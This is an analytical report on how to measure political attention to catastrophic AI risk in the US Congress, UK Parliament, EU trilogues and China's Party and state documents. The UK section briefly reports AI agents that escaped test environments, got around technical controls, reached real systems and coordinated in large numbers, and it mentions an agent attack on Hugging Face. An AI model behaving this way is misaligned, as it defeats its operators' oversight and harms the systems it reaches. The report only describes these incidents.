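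Congress held at least two hearings connected to AI in early December. On 1 December, a House subcommittee held "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). Its four witnesses included the mathematician Terence Tao and a co-founder of a biotechnology company. The subject was AI's benefits, although a member could still have asked about misuse. Two days later, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, amid concerns about advanced chips reaching China. Both hearings could be counted as political attention to AI, but neither was called to examine catastrophic risk.

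In January, Democrats gain control of "the committee gavels, the hearing calendar, subpoena power, and the legislative agenda", according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Casar and his colleagues will no longer need to ask a Republican Speaker for hearings. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, is in a similar position. While in the minority, she asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to test four popular chatbots. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, and that Hassan now plans hearings on AI safety. Those hearings would be counted only after the election, even though she was already concerned before it.

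The change can also lower the count. Hawley will lose his chair when Republicans become the minority, even if he remains worried about rogue AI. The total will depend on which Democrats take over and what they choose to investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks Democrats' promises, which also cover Nvidia, data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's companies. Many AI hearings in 2027 may therefore have little to do with catastrophe. House Democrats have also discussed a select committee on AI, which would add a new forum. But Lau and colleagues note reports that some incoming committee leaders oppose it to protect their own committees' powers.

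If the number of hearings on catastrophic AI risk rose from two in 2026 to eight in 2027, the 1/R formula, with hearings as R, would make the risk look a quarter as neglected as before. Congress would be giving the risk more agenda space, but this could happen without any member becoming more worried about it.

A researcher can partly separate the effect of new chairs from that of growing concern by tracking what members who serve in both Congresses do without a chair's permission, such as introducing bills and signing letters. Moran, for example, raised uncontrollable AI research in 2025, co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act in 2026 and now co-chairs a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. If members like him are about as active in 2027 as before while hearings quadruple, the new chairs are the more likely cause. If these members all become more active, concern has probably grown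 as well. That is quite possible, since more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate.

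## United Kingdom and European Union: ministerial statements and trilogue positions

A British minister's statement carries more weight than a hearing in Congress, which does not commit the US government. Ministers sit in Parliament and usually belong to a party with a majority in the House of Commons, so the government can normally carry out what they announce there. Under the convention of *collective responsibility*, the minister's colleagues in government must also defend agreed policy in public or resign. A statement by a *backbencher*, an MP with no government or opposition post, shows only what that MP thinks.

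The European Union has no government of this kind. Three institutions make its laws together, and they settle their hardest disputes in private.

### Who controls each kind of British record

Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, contains several kinds of statement about AI, and Stanford HAI's count of UK mentions does not tell them apart. They differ in who picks the subject and in whether they bind the government:

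| Form | Who chooses the subject | Who chooses the words | Commits the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral statement | Minister | Minister, who then takes questions in the chamber | Yes |
| Written statement | Minister | Minister, with no questions | Yes |
| Answer to a question | The MP or peer who asks | Minister | Yes, but often to very little |
| Debate | Whoever controls that slot of time | Each speaker | Only the minister's speech does |
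| Select committee report | The committee | The committee | No |

An oral statement takes chamber time that MPs could have spent on something else, while a written one takes none. If attention is scarce, an oral statement is therefore the stronger sign of it.

The government controls most debating time in the main chamber, but backbenchers can also open debates in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened one on AI safety there on 10 December 2025. A minister gives the last speech in these debates and MPs cannot vote on the topic, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The debate is good evidence of Mohamed's concern but weaker evidence of the government's, because a minister had to attend whatever the subject was.

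Ministers' answers to parliamentary questions are easy to misread as government attention, because the questioner chooses the topic. In February 2026 a member asked how the government was coordinating its preparations for losing control of AI. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), then a junior technology minister, replied that the possibility "is taken seriously by many experts". His sentence describes what experts think. In January he had also answered a question about AI and weapons of mass destruction, saying that AI should be regulated at the point of use and pointing to existing laws. A researcher could reasonably count each question as attention from the member who asked it, and credit the government only for what the answer added to its known policy.

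The titles of parliamentary questions, like those of congressional hearings, can obscure discussion of catastrophic risk. On 20 May 2026, ministers were asked how they were helping to ensure that AI "is developed responsibly". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that, in the follow-up, an MP cited warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks comparable to nuclear or biological threats. A search limited to the questions printed in advance would have missed this exchange.

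### Ministers' statements from 2023 to 2026

The British government's best-known response to catastrophic AI risk, hosting the first AI Safety Summit, left almost no immediate record in Hansard because Parliament was not sitting. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The parliamentary session had ended on 26 October, the day the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, told an audience at the Royal Society that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. A count of parliamentary statements for the week of the summit would therefore be zero, even though Sunak devoted two days to the subject.

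Two statements from early 2025 show how the choice between oral and written form can matter. On 13 January Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, made an oral statement on the government's plan for AI opportunities. In the part that Parallel Parliament reproduces, he began with growth, jobs, healthcare and education. Six weeks later he addressed the dangers of AI in a written statement. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), named after the government body that tests advanced AI models, reproduces the version repeated to the House of Lords. Kyle cited the international report led by Yoshua Bengio and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse. According to Parallel Parliament, he added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks and that the country could not safely ignore them.

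The Commons spent about an hour on the statement about AI opportunities and no time on the one about risks. Two statements are too few to establish a pattern, and the opportunities plan was a larger announcement that would probably have been made in an oral statement anyway. But a researcher who counted only oral statements would have missed the warning about risks.

The danger had become less hypothetical by September 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments over the summer. On 7 September, Narayan, now a minister attending Cabinet, published a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). It described agents that got around technical controls, reached real systems they were not meant to reach and, in one case, coordinated in their hundreds over several days. One of the incidents happened at the AI Security Institute. Narayan stressed that all of them arose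 in testing or development, and that existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented them. He also warned that AI capabilities advancing faster than the means of controlling them could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security.

The statement clearly concerns AI systems acting against their operators' intentions, although Narayan did not use the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "loss of control". He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. The only bill he named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of critical services such as health and energy to manage cyber threats better. He did not mention a bill to regulate frontier AI developers.

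Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models. In evidence from October 2025 published by UK Parliament, a witness said the promised bill was delayed and was expected to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when peers questioned the government about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, the minister pointed instead to a "regulation for growth Bill".

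A government with a majority can usually pass a bill if it wants one, so the absence of a bill more likely reflects a choice about how to act than a lack of attention. Narayan's statement shows considerable attention to autonomous AI and a preference for money, guidance and existing cyber rules. The day after the statement, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a backbench bill to ban the development of superintelligence but were exploring narrower measures on national security.

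### The committees' September

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to present the backbench bill on 8 September. Six days later he appeared in the record as chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill, outright bans on some uses and a single AI regulator with power to punish wrongdoing.

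This document and the statement of 7 September are mostly about different dangers, although together they look like Parliament demanding action on the danger the minister had described. The full report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples include sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. The committee began the inquiry in July 2025, a year before the summer's incidents.

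Some of the proposals in the committee's report would still matter in a catastrophe. The committee objected that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that companies deal with the AI Security Institute only voluntarily. A researcher should probably code the report as showing strong attention to regulating AI and weak attention to catastrophic risk, and Sobel's bill as the reverse. Both came from Sobel within a week, so his committee's remit plausibly explains much of the difference.

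Neither committed the government. Labour members held six of the committee's twelve seats, and Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and a peer with no party held the rest. So government MPs can endorse a report that ministers then ignore, although by convention ministers publish a reply.

Committees also write letters, which can address catastrophic AI risk more directly than their reports do. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan for the government's view of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the same letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient. Counts of debates and statements do not include this letter.

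Other letters show the limits of British openness. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the AI Security Institute's director that a meeting requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. Later that month the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulating AI. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, but had published an article in the *Times* setting out the approach, and enclosed a copy. A letter to the Cabinet would normally have stayed confidential, and a researcher reading only Hansard would have missed the article too.

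The committee then held a public session on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic testified first, then representatives of four AI companies, and finally the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The next day, Byrne announced a long inquiry and spoke of whistleblowers' warnings about "the catastrophic risks that lie ahead" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The session is the nearest British equivalent of Hawley's Senate hearing, and it has the same limits as evidence of government policy.

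### An announcement in the wrong forum

The strongest British signal of 2026 came on 30 November, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the select committees. The transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), records him saying early on that he had something significant to say about AI. When Byrne asked about systems advancing faster than anyone could make them safe, Burnham read from a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its staff believed, though with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

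Burnham said that humans had to remain in control and set out four principles. The first three were control at every level, openness by developers about risks, and checks by independent experts. Byrne (2026) records the fourth in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* as developing AI for good and keeping it out of the hands of bad actors. Byrne remarked that the principles echoed a report his committee had published a fortnight earlier.

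An answer to a question is usually a weak signal because somebody else picked the subject. But Burnham had prepared this announcement, taken advice on it and chosen the occasion, so his answer served the same function as an oral statement. The functional equivalence here is between two forums in the same country. A researcher who applied a fixed rule such as "oral statements count fully, answers count half" would underweight the head of government's clearest warning about loss of control.

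The announcement could also be counted four times, because four official documents concern the same decision to speak. In addition to the transcript, there are two letters that Downing Street published on the same day, one from the AI Security Institute (2026) and one by Burnham (2026), *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, and a press release that followed.

10 Downing Street's press release *We need to draw a line in the sand* said Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He had spoken privately to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. In the release, the government again promised to pass the cyber security bill but did not mention a bill on frontier AI.

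The Cabinet committee may become the most important place in British politics for discussing catastrophic AI risk, but outsiders will see very little of its discussions. Governments do not publish the minutes of such committees at the time, and the National Archives generally receives them after about twenty years. If ministers discuss questions there that they would otherwise have debated in the Commons, the public record could show less attention to the risk even as ministers pay more.

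### From proposal to law in the European Union

An EU law passes through stages that differ greatly in openness. The AI Act took the following route:

1. **Commission proposal.** The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the law and publishes it. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021.
2. **Parliament position.** Committees of the directly elected European Parliament negotiate amendments, and the whole Parliament can vote on the result. It adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.
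3. **Council mandate.** The Council represents the 27 national governments. Their officials go through the text in closed working parties, and ambassadors or ministers then agree on a common position. The Council often works in parallel with Parliament and in this case finished first, in December 2022.
4. **Trilogue.** Negotiators from the three institutions meet privately to agree on a single text. They reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023.
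5. **Final text.** Parliament and the Council each approve the deal. They did so in March and May 2024.

Trilogues are informal. Martines (2018) explains in *Transparency of Legislative Procedures and Access to Acts of Trilogues* that a trilogue agreement has no force until the institutions approve it through their own procedures. Those votes seldom reopen a deal, so a researcher who reads the final debate in Parliament is reading speeches about a deal that others have already negotiated.

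Courthouse News describes the negotiators' main working paper as a table with four columns. The first three contain the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position. The fourth contains the provisional compromise, or a preliminary suggestion from the presidency, the member state that chairs the Council for six months and negotiates on its behalf. The first three columns are usually public in some form by the time talks begin, but a reader would need the fourth to see who was giving way on what.

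### What the General Court decided

In July 2015 Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official, asked Parliament for the tables from negotiations then under way on subjects such as policing and data protection. Agence Europe's *Documents used in ongoing legislative negotiations between EU institutions* reports that Parliament identified seven tables and released five in full. It blanked out the fourth column of the other two, arguing that disclosure would harm the negotiations.

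De Capitani sued. Parliament released the missing columns in 2016, once the law they concerned was finished, but he continued the case. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges agreed that he still had an interest in it because Parliament could withhold such information again.

In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the General Court of the European Union annulled Parliament's refusal to release the fourth column of the trilogue tables. The court held that no general presumption allows an institution to withhold that column while negotiations continue. It also rejected the Council's argument that the tables lay outside the legislative process, in a passage that EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes. An institution can still refuse a request, but it has to show how releasing the specific document would seriously undermine its decision-making.

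The judgment made trilogues more open in law than in practice. Access Info, which campaigns for access to official documents, notes that the court did not require institutions to publish the tables unprompted. People have to request them, and officials judge each request separately. Agence Europe's *Mr De Capitani to bring new case on access to documents* later reported that De Capitani was dissatisfied with how the institutions complied and planned another case.

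Timing is a further obstacle. Under the EU's rules on access to documents, an institution has 15 working days to answer a request and can take another 15 if the document is very long. The worst dispute of the AI Act negotiations broke out on 10 November 2023, and the negotiators settled it on 8 December. If someone had registered a request on 10 November, the answer would have been due on 1 December, or on 22 December with an extension, two weeks after the deal.

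### General-purpose models in the AI Act talks

That dispute was over *general-purpose models*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which companies can adapt to many uses. It is the part of the AI Act closest to catastrophic risk. The institutions' published positions reflect how quickly the technology had changed since 2021:

| Institution | Published position | Position in the closed talks, late 2023 |
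|---|---|---|
| Commission | 2021: rules for particular uses of AI, with no separate duties for general-purpose models | Some duties for all such models, more for the most powerful, with codes of practice |
| Parliament | 2023: binding duties for developers, including reducing foreseeable risks to health and safety | Binding duties, strictest for the most powerful models |
| Council | 2022: some of the rules for high-risk uses would extend to general-purpose AI, with details to follow | Divided after France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the models |

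In October negotiators seemed to be converging on two tiers of duties, with the heavier tier for the most powerful models. On 10 November a technical meeting broke down because large member states wanted to drop the idea. About a week later Reuters obtained a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models, at first without penalties. Spain, which held the presidency, had to negotiate with Parliament for a Council whose three largest economies opposed the emerging compromise.

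The final deal kept binding duties, with additional ones for models posing what the law calls "systemic risk", a broader idea than catastrophe. The official documents show the Council asking for some rules in 2022 and approving rules in 2024. Evidence of the attempt to remove them comes mainly from press reports, which relied on leaked documents and accounts of confidential meetings.

Leaks are valuable evidence, but they are an unrepresentative sample. People leak to help their side, and journalists are more interested in disputes than in text that everyone quickly accepted. France is prominent in the leaked record, but a government that quietly supported strict duties for dangerous models throughout 2023 could easily be missing from it.

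The leaked paper shows that three governments spent time on rules for powerful AI. But observers linked the French and German position to the interests of domestic developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and the main argument was that regulation should not hold back European companies. The paper is therefore strong evidence of political attention to general-purpose models but weak evidence of concern about mass death or loss of control. Researchers should record the subject of a position separately from its direction.

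### The omnibus of 2026

The second set of AI trilogues dealt with the *AI omnibus*, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Its main purpose was to postpone the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control safety components in products. The Commission wanted the start date to depend partly on when technical standards were ready, while Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The negotiators also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

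The omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the AI Act. The omnibus trilogues were just as closed, but the institutions had less to negotiate because they broadly agreed on a delay. There was no public rupture like the one in November 2023.

The two files therefore differ greatly in how much attention they show to catastrophic risk. The AI Act talks included a serious dispute over the most powerful models, while the omnibus was mainly about timetables for other kinds of AI. A count of "EU negotiations on AI" would score them equally, and a keyword search for "high-risk" might even rank the omnibus higher.

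### Openness by forum

The EU's public record becomes thinner when its politicians are working hardest. European Parliament committees meet in public and broadcast their sessions, but once a file moves into trilogue, the same members may spend whole nights on it in private.

Suppose politicians discuss a law 20 times in a year, 10 times in an open forum where 80% of discussions enter the public record and 10 times in a closed forum where 20% do. The record then contains 8 + 2 = 10 discussions. The next year they again discuss it 20 times, but 15 of the discussions are in the closed forum, so the record contains 4 + 3 = 7. Recorded attention has fallen by 30%, even though the politicians discussed the law just as often.

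A single coverage figure for "democracies" would hide differences in openness between forums. Britain's Cabinet committee and the EU's trilogues are probably closer in openness to some meetings of Chinese leaders than to a Commons debate, at least during the discussions. Democracies have an advantage afterwards, since a journalist can safely publish a leaked paper, a citizen can sue for a document and a committee chair can demand an explanation. Researchers should therefore estimate coverage for each forum and, where possible, for each stage of a file.

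### One file and 27 governments

Researchers must also decide whose attention an EU law represents. All 27 national governments had a say in the AI Act, so a researcher could credit it to each of them. If the Act were the only signal in the data, the EU would then score 27, and the 1/R formula would make the risk look 27 times as neglected in a country that had passed one comparable national law. That result would be absurd, because the 27 governments shared one negotiation and did not each write a law.

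Leaving out the AI Act, as the AI Index's national totals do, is no better, because the EU's score would be zero and 1/0 is undefined.

The most defensible approach is to count the AI Act once, in a separate row for the EU, and to credit a member state only for what its own politicians did. The joint paper of November 2023 would count for France, Germany and Italy. A debate on the Act in the German parliament would count for Germany, but a vote in the Council would usually add nothing, because every government has to take a position there. This method still understates the attention of governments that worked through Brussels without producing a paper, and small states that rely on the EU for most of their technology policy will look less attentive than they are.

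The legislative stages need a similar rule. A single law could produce around ten signals from a proposal, two negotiating positions, several trilogues and two final votes, and more if the talks went badly and needed extra sessions. Counting each institution's position once per file prevents deadlock from raising the count, although it discards information about how much time the politicians spent.

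## Party and state signals in China

China's leaders settle most major policies in private and then publish the results. The EU's institutions publish their opening positions before trilogue negotiations, but the Chinese Communist Party seldom does, so outsiders can rarely tell who wanted what. The public record is still large and includes plans, speeches and official summaries of closed meetings. Some of these documents have far more authority than a committee hearing in Washington. To use them, a researcher has to know who is behind each document and whether it contains anything new.

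### Who decides and who ratifies

The Party decides on policy, and state bodies turn its decisions into laws, budgets and rules. These are the main offices and bodies:

- **General Secretary:** Xi Jinping leads the Party and chairs the Politburo.
- **Politburo Standing Committee:** seven leaders, including the premier and the chairman of the legislature's own standing committee. They hold the most power and publish very little about their meetings.
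- **Politburo:** a little over 20 senior leaders, who meet about once a month.
- **Central Committee:** about 200 full members, who usually meet once a year in a *plenum* to approve major decisions.
- **State Council:** the government, which the premier heads. Its ministries and agencies write most of China's AI rules.
- **National People's Congress:** the legislature, which meets every March to approve plans, budgets and reports. Its standing committee passes most laws during the rest of the year.

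The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026–30, went through most of these bodies. China's leaders took it up at three Politburo meetings and a plenum before the National People's Congress approved it in March 2026. People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局会议*, an official list of Politburo meetings, gives the main dates. In July 2025 the Politburo called a plenum for October to consider proposals for the plan, and in September it went over the main issues. On 27 February 2026 it discussed the government's draft of the plan and the draft Government Work Report, the only document that the AI Index searches for China's legislative mentions of AI.

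The Party also oversees the legislature's agenda. At a meeting on 30 January 2026, the Politburo reviewed the work of the Party groups inside the legislature's standing committee, the State Council, the top court and other bodies, and approved their plans for the year, according to the Taiwanese news report *中共政治局 要求維護「黨中央領導」* (UDN, 2026).

### Which documents have the most authority

The table lists the main documents in rough order of authority, starting with the highest:

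| Document | Who is behind it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | Central Committee, on a draft from the Politburo | About once a year |
| Five-Year Plan | Central Committee sets the direction, the government drafts it and the legislature approves it | Every five years |
| Readout of a Politburo meeting | Politburo | About once a month |
| Readout of a study session | General Secretary | Every seven or eight weeks on average |
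| Government Work Report | Premier, after the Politburo has discussed the draft | Once a year |
| Government policies and agency rules | State Council or its ministries | Irregularly |
| Work report of the legislature's standing committee | Its chairman | Once a year |
| Proposals to the legislature | Individual deputies | Mostly in March |

The order is approximate because authority can be legal or political. An agency rule binds companies, while a *readout*, the official summary of a closed meeting, does not. But officials treat Xi's recorded words as instructions, and an agency is unlikely to issue a rule that contradicts them.

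The length of a political statement is a poor guide to its authority. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a regulatory system for AI safety. According to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, this was one line in a decision about reform in general. That line commits the Party, even though it is far shorter than a 100-minute hearing in Congress that committed nobody.

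The most authoritative documents are infrequent, so counts for single years can be misleading. A Five-Year Plan that discusses AI at length raises the count only for 2026, even if officials spend all of 2027 carrying it out.

### How a collective study session works

A *collective study session* is a meeting at which the Politburo hears an expert lecture on a chosen subject and the General Secretary speaks. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, established the practice in 2002. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, describes the preparation, and translated readouts show the rest:

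1. **Subject.** The General Secretary chooses a subject he considers a priority.
2. **Preparation.** Party officials pick an expert and work on the lecture with him or her. A professor who lectured in 2013 said that this took over three months, and there can be up to three rehearsals.
3. **Lecture and discussion.** The session lasts about two hours, and the lecture usually takes up most of it. Sometimes Politburo members give presentations instead.
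4. **Speech.** The General Secretary gives his own views.
5. **Readout.** Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes a summary, nearly all of it about the General Secretary's speech.

A study session is therefore strong evidence that the General Secretary wants the leadership to attend to a subject. It is weaker evidence of what other members think, because the readouts cover their discussion in only a few words. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), lists other uses of the sessions, such as sending signals to lower officials, building consensus among leaders and improving their image. ChinaTalk adds that leaders typically use a session to settle and publicise a view they have already formed.

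Because sessions take time to prepare, researchers should date the attention from before the session itself. ChinaTalk suggests that the AI session of April 2025 may have been a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide notice that winter. If officials began preparing in January, Xi was interested three months before the first public sign of it.

The public cannot read the lectures on AI that experts have given the Politburo, so what they said remains unknown. The legislature's standing committee, which is less powerful, has been more open about its lectures. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* presents one that Tan gave the committee on AI's development and social impact, and the lecture is available in Chinese and English.

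### The AI sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI that the public knows of. UDN's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026) describes AI as the only frontier technology to have been the subject of two. The table compares the sessions, using DigiChina's translation of the 2018 readout and, for 2025, CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). (CSET is a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.)

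| | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | State and trends of AI development | Strengthening AI's development and supervision |
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Development | Lead in basic theory, master core technologies, use AI in industry and public services | Become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software, apply AI across industry and science |
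| Risk | Analyse and prevent "potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Rules | Study legal, ethical and social issues, improve laws and ethical principles | Speed up laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards |
| Monitoring and emergencies | Nothing | Systems for monitoring the technology, early warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | Competition | Cooperation, help for developing countries, shared rules |

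The 2018 and 2025 readouts are both mainly about development. In both, Xi wanted China to catch up in core technologies and spread AI through the economy, and asked for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. The remarks on risk came near the end of a paragraph about public services in 2018, but had their own paragraph in 2025, one of six on Xi's speech.

In English, the sentences on risks and rules run to about 75 words in both readouts, but they take up more of the 2025 readout because it is much shorter. They account for about 13% of the summary of Xi's speech in the Chinese text, which CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) prints next to an English version. The bigger change is that Xi went from asking officials to prevent "potential risks", which could mean almost anything, to asking for a monitoring and emergency system, which needs staff, procedures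 and some idea of what an emergency would be.

The CSIS version includes a sentence, missing from CSET's English translation, in which Xi admits to weaknesses in China's basic theory and core technologies. The omission doesn't affect the passage on risk, but it shows why researchers should code the Chinese original where they can.

### Growing concern or a safety clause

Specialists disagreed about what the 2025 session meant. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. He expected regulation to follow soon and thought people working on AI safety in China were gaining influence, though still a minority.

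ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor also saw something new in the language and compared it with documents from the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in international work on AI safety. The association's goals included "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". If Xi's call for early warning came from the same circle of experts, he may have had catastrophic risks in mind.

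The wording may have other origins. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, noted that Chinese ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan from February 2025 already referred to similar mechanisms. Officials could use an emergency system for a huge data leak as well as for a loss of control. Wagner and Zhou thought it was plausible that the Politburo had discussed the most severe risks, though this had not been confirmed. They concluded that Xi had amplified China's existing position without changing its direction.

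Others in the forum read the session as mostly about development. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, emphasised the spread of AI through the economy, which she believed China saw as the way to compete with the United States. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argued that Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed. The readout did not mention large language models, AI agents or superintelligence.

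Toner and ChinaTalk's contributor drew different conclusions from the choice of lecturer. Toner noted that Zheng specialised in computer vision and pattern recognition, not in the areas then advancing fastest, and took this as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in those areas. ChinaTalk's contributor noted that both men who had lectured the Politburo on AI had spoken publicly about its risks, and that Gao had co-written a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both observations can be true, but neither reveals much about the session without the text of the lecture.

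Most of the text fits the interpretation that the session was about development, but Xi can want AI throughout the economy and also worry about it more than he did in 2018. The readout is good evidence that he considered AI risks serious enough to need an emergency system. It is weak evidence either way on whether he was concerned about catastrophic risk, because he named no specific danger and the readout condenses two hours into a few minutes' reading. A researcher should probably code the session as strong attention to AI, clear attention to AI risk, and unknown (not zero) attention to catastrophe.

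### AI as a tool in later sessions

On 28 November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the internet. CSET concluded in the introduction to its *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) that Xi seemed to see AI more as a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet. That is a political use of AI and has little to do with losing control of an AI system.

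The Party journal *Qiushi* published a fuller account of Xi's speech in its issue of 1 December 2026, as HK01's *習近平《求是》刊文：過不了互聯網這關，就無法過長期執政這一關* reported. In this text Xi asked for regulation of AI by type and level of risk, and for action against deepfakes, data leaks and services that encourage addiction. So he had paid some attention to AI's harms, though not to catastrophic ones. Researchers should date this signal to November 2025, when Xi spoke, and not count the article as new attention in December 2026.

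The Politburo again treated AI as a tool on 30 July 2026, when it studied the modernisation of the armed forces. According to Xinhua's readout, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), Xi called for greater military use of unmanned and intelligent technology. Military AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but the readout contains no warning about losing control. Like the joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, it is evidence of attention to AI but not of concern about catastrophe.

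### The documents of March 2026

China's annual political meetings in March 2026 produced several documents about AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a review of these documents by the newsletter AI Safety in China, found 30 mentions of AI in the plan. Much of this content concerned chips, computing power, data and the use of AI in industry. Jobs also came up repeatedly, with promises to monitor AI's effect on employment and retrain workers.

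The plan also covers safety in more detail than its predecessor, which referred only briefly to AI safety technology. It provides for stronger registration of algorithms, security assessments, better laws and risk management over AI's "full lifecycle", with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The last three items closely match Xi's remarks at the study session eleven months earlier, and officials at every level must follow them as part of the plan until 2030.

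The only risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. AI Safety in China makes a fair point that general wording is sensible in a document that has to last five years, but the drafters still chose three examples, all of them ordinary harms. This is only modest evidence that catastrophe was not their main concern, because a short list of familiar examples would also be the easiest thing for dozens of ministries to agree on.

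The plan's most novel phrase is "exploring pathways towards AGI development". According to the review, the phrase is cautious, because "exploring" does not imply a deadline or confidence in a particular method, and the Chinese term does not necessarily mean what AGI means in English. Either way, the phrase is weak evidence of attention to catastrophic risk, because it shows interest in building more general AI rather than worry about it.

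The Government Work Report changed less. In 2024 it briefly mentioned AI, and in 2025 it also named specific technologies such as large models. In 2026 Premier Li Qiang called for faster adoption of AI agents and, for the first time in a work report, for "improving AI governance". The phrase is vague, but it is a change that would not show up in the AI Index, which counts at most one mention a year.

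A less widely read report by the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning agency, was more specific. It called for faster construction of a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. A year earlier, the commission had referred only to including safety and ethics in AI research and applications. At a press conference, the minister for industry stressed safety and said AI must "remain under the control of people". That sounds like a reference to loss of control, but it may have been a stock phrase, because Chinese officials have asked for controllable AI since at least 2018.

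The legislature's own message was almost the same as in 2025. Zhao Leji, who chairs its standing committee, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). AI Safety in China found one difference, which was that AI now had its own sentence instead of a place in a list of new technologies. A researcher who watched only the legislature would miss that AI safety got its most detailed treatment so far in a Five-Year Plan that same month.

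### Deputies' proposals

Individual deputies often go further than the official documents. In March 2025 Quan Heng, a deputy from Shanghai, and several others proposed a national AI law. It would sort AI applications into four groups, from prohibited practices to low-risk systems. The full text is not public, and Geopolitechs relied on the points that the newspaper *Legal Daily* disclosed.

In March 2026, the clearest warning about loss of control came from the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets alongside the legislature. Qi Xiangdong, one of its members, said that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Miao Wei, a former minister for industry, proposed an emergency system for AI security that would span several government departments and include regular drills.

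Proposals of this kind, like a British backbencher's speech, do not commit the leadership. Some speakers also have a commercial interest. Qi, for example, chairs a cybersecurity company and wanted more use of AI in cyber defence. His warning may well be sincere, but a researcher should not treat it as the view of the Chinese government.

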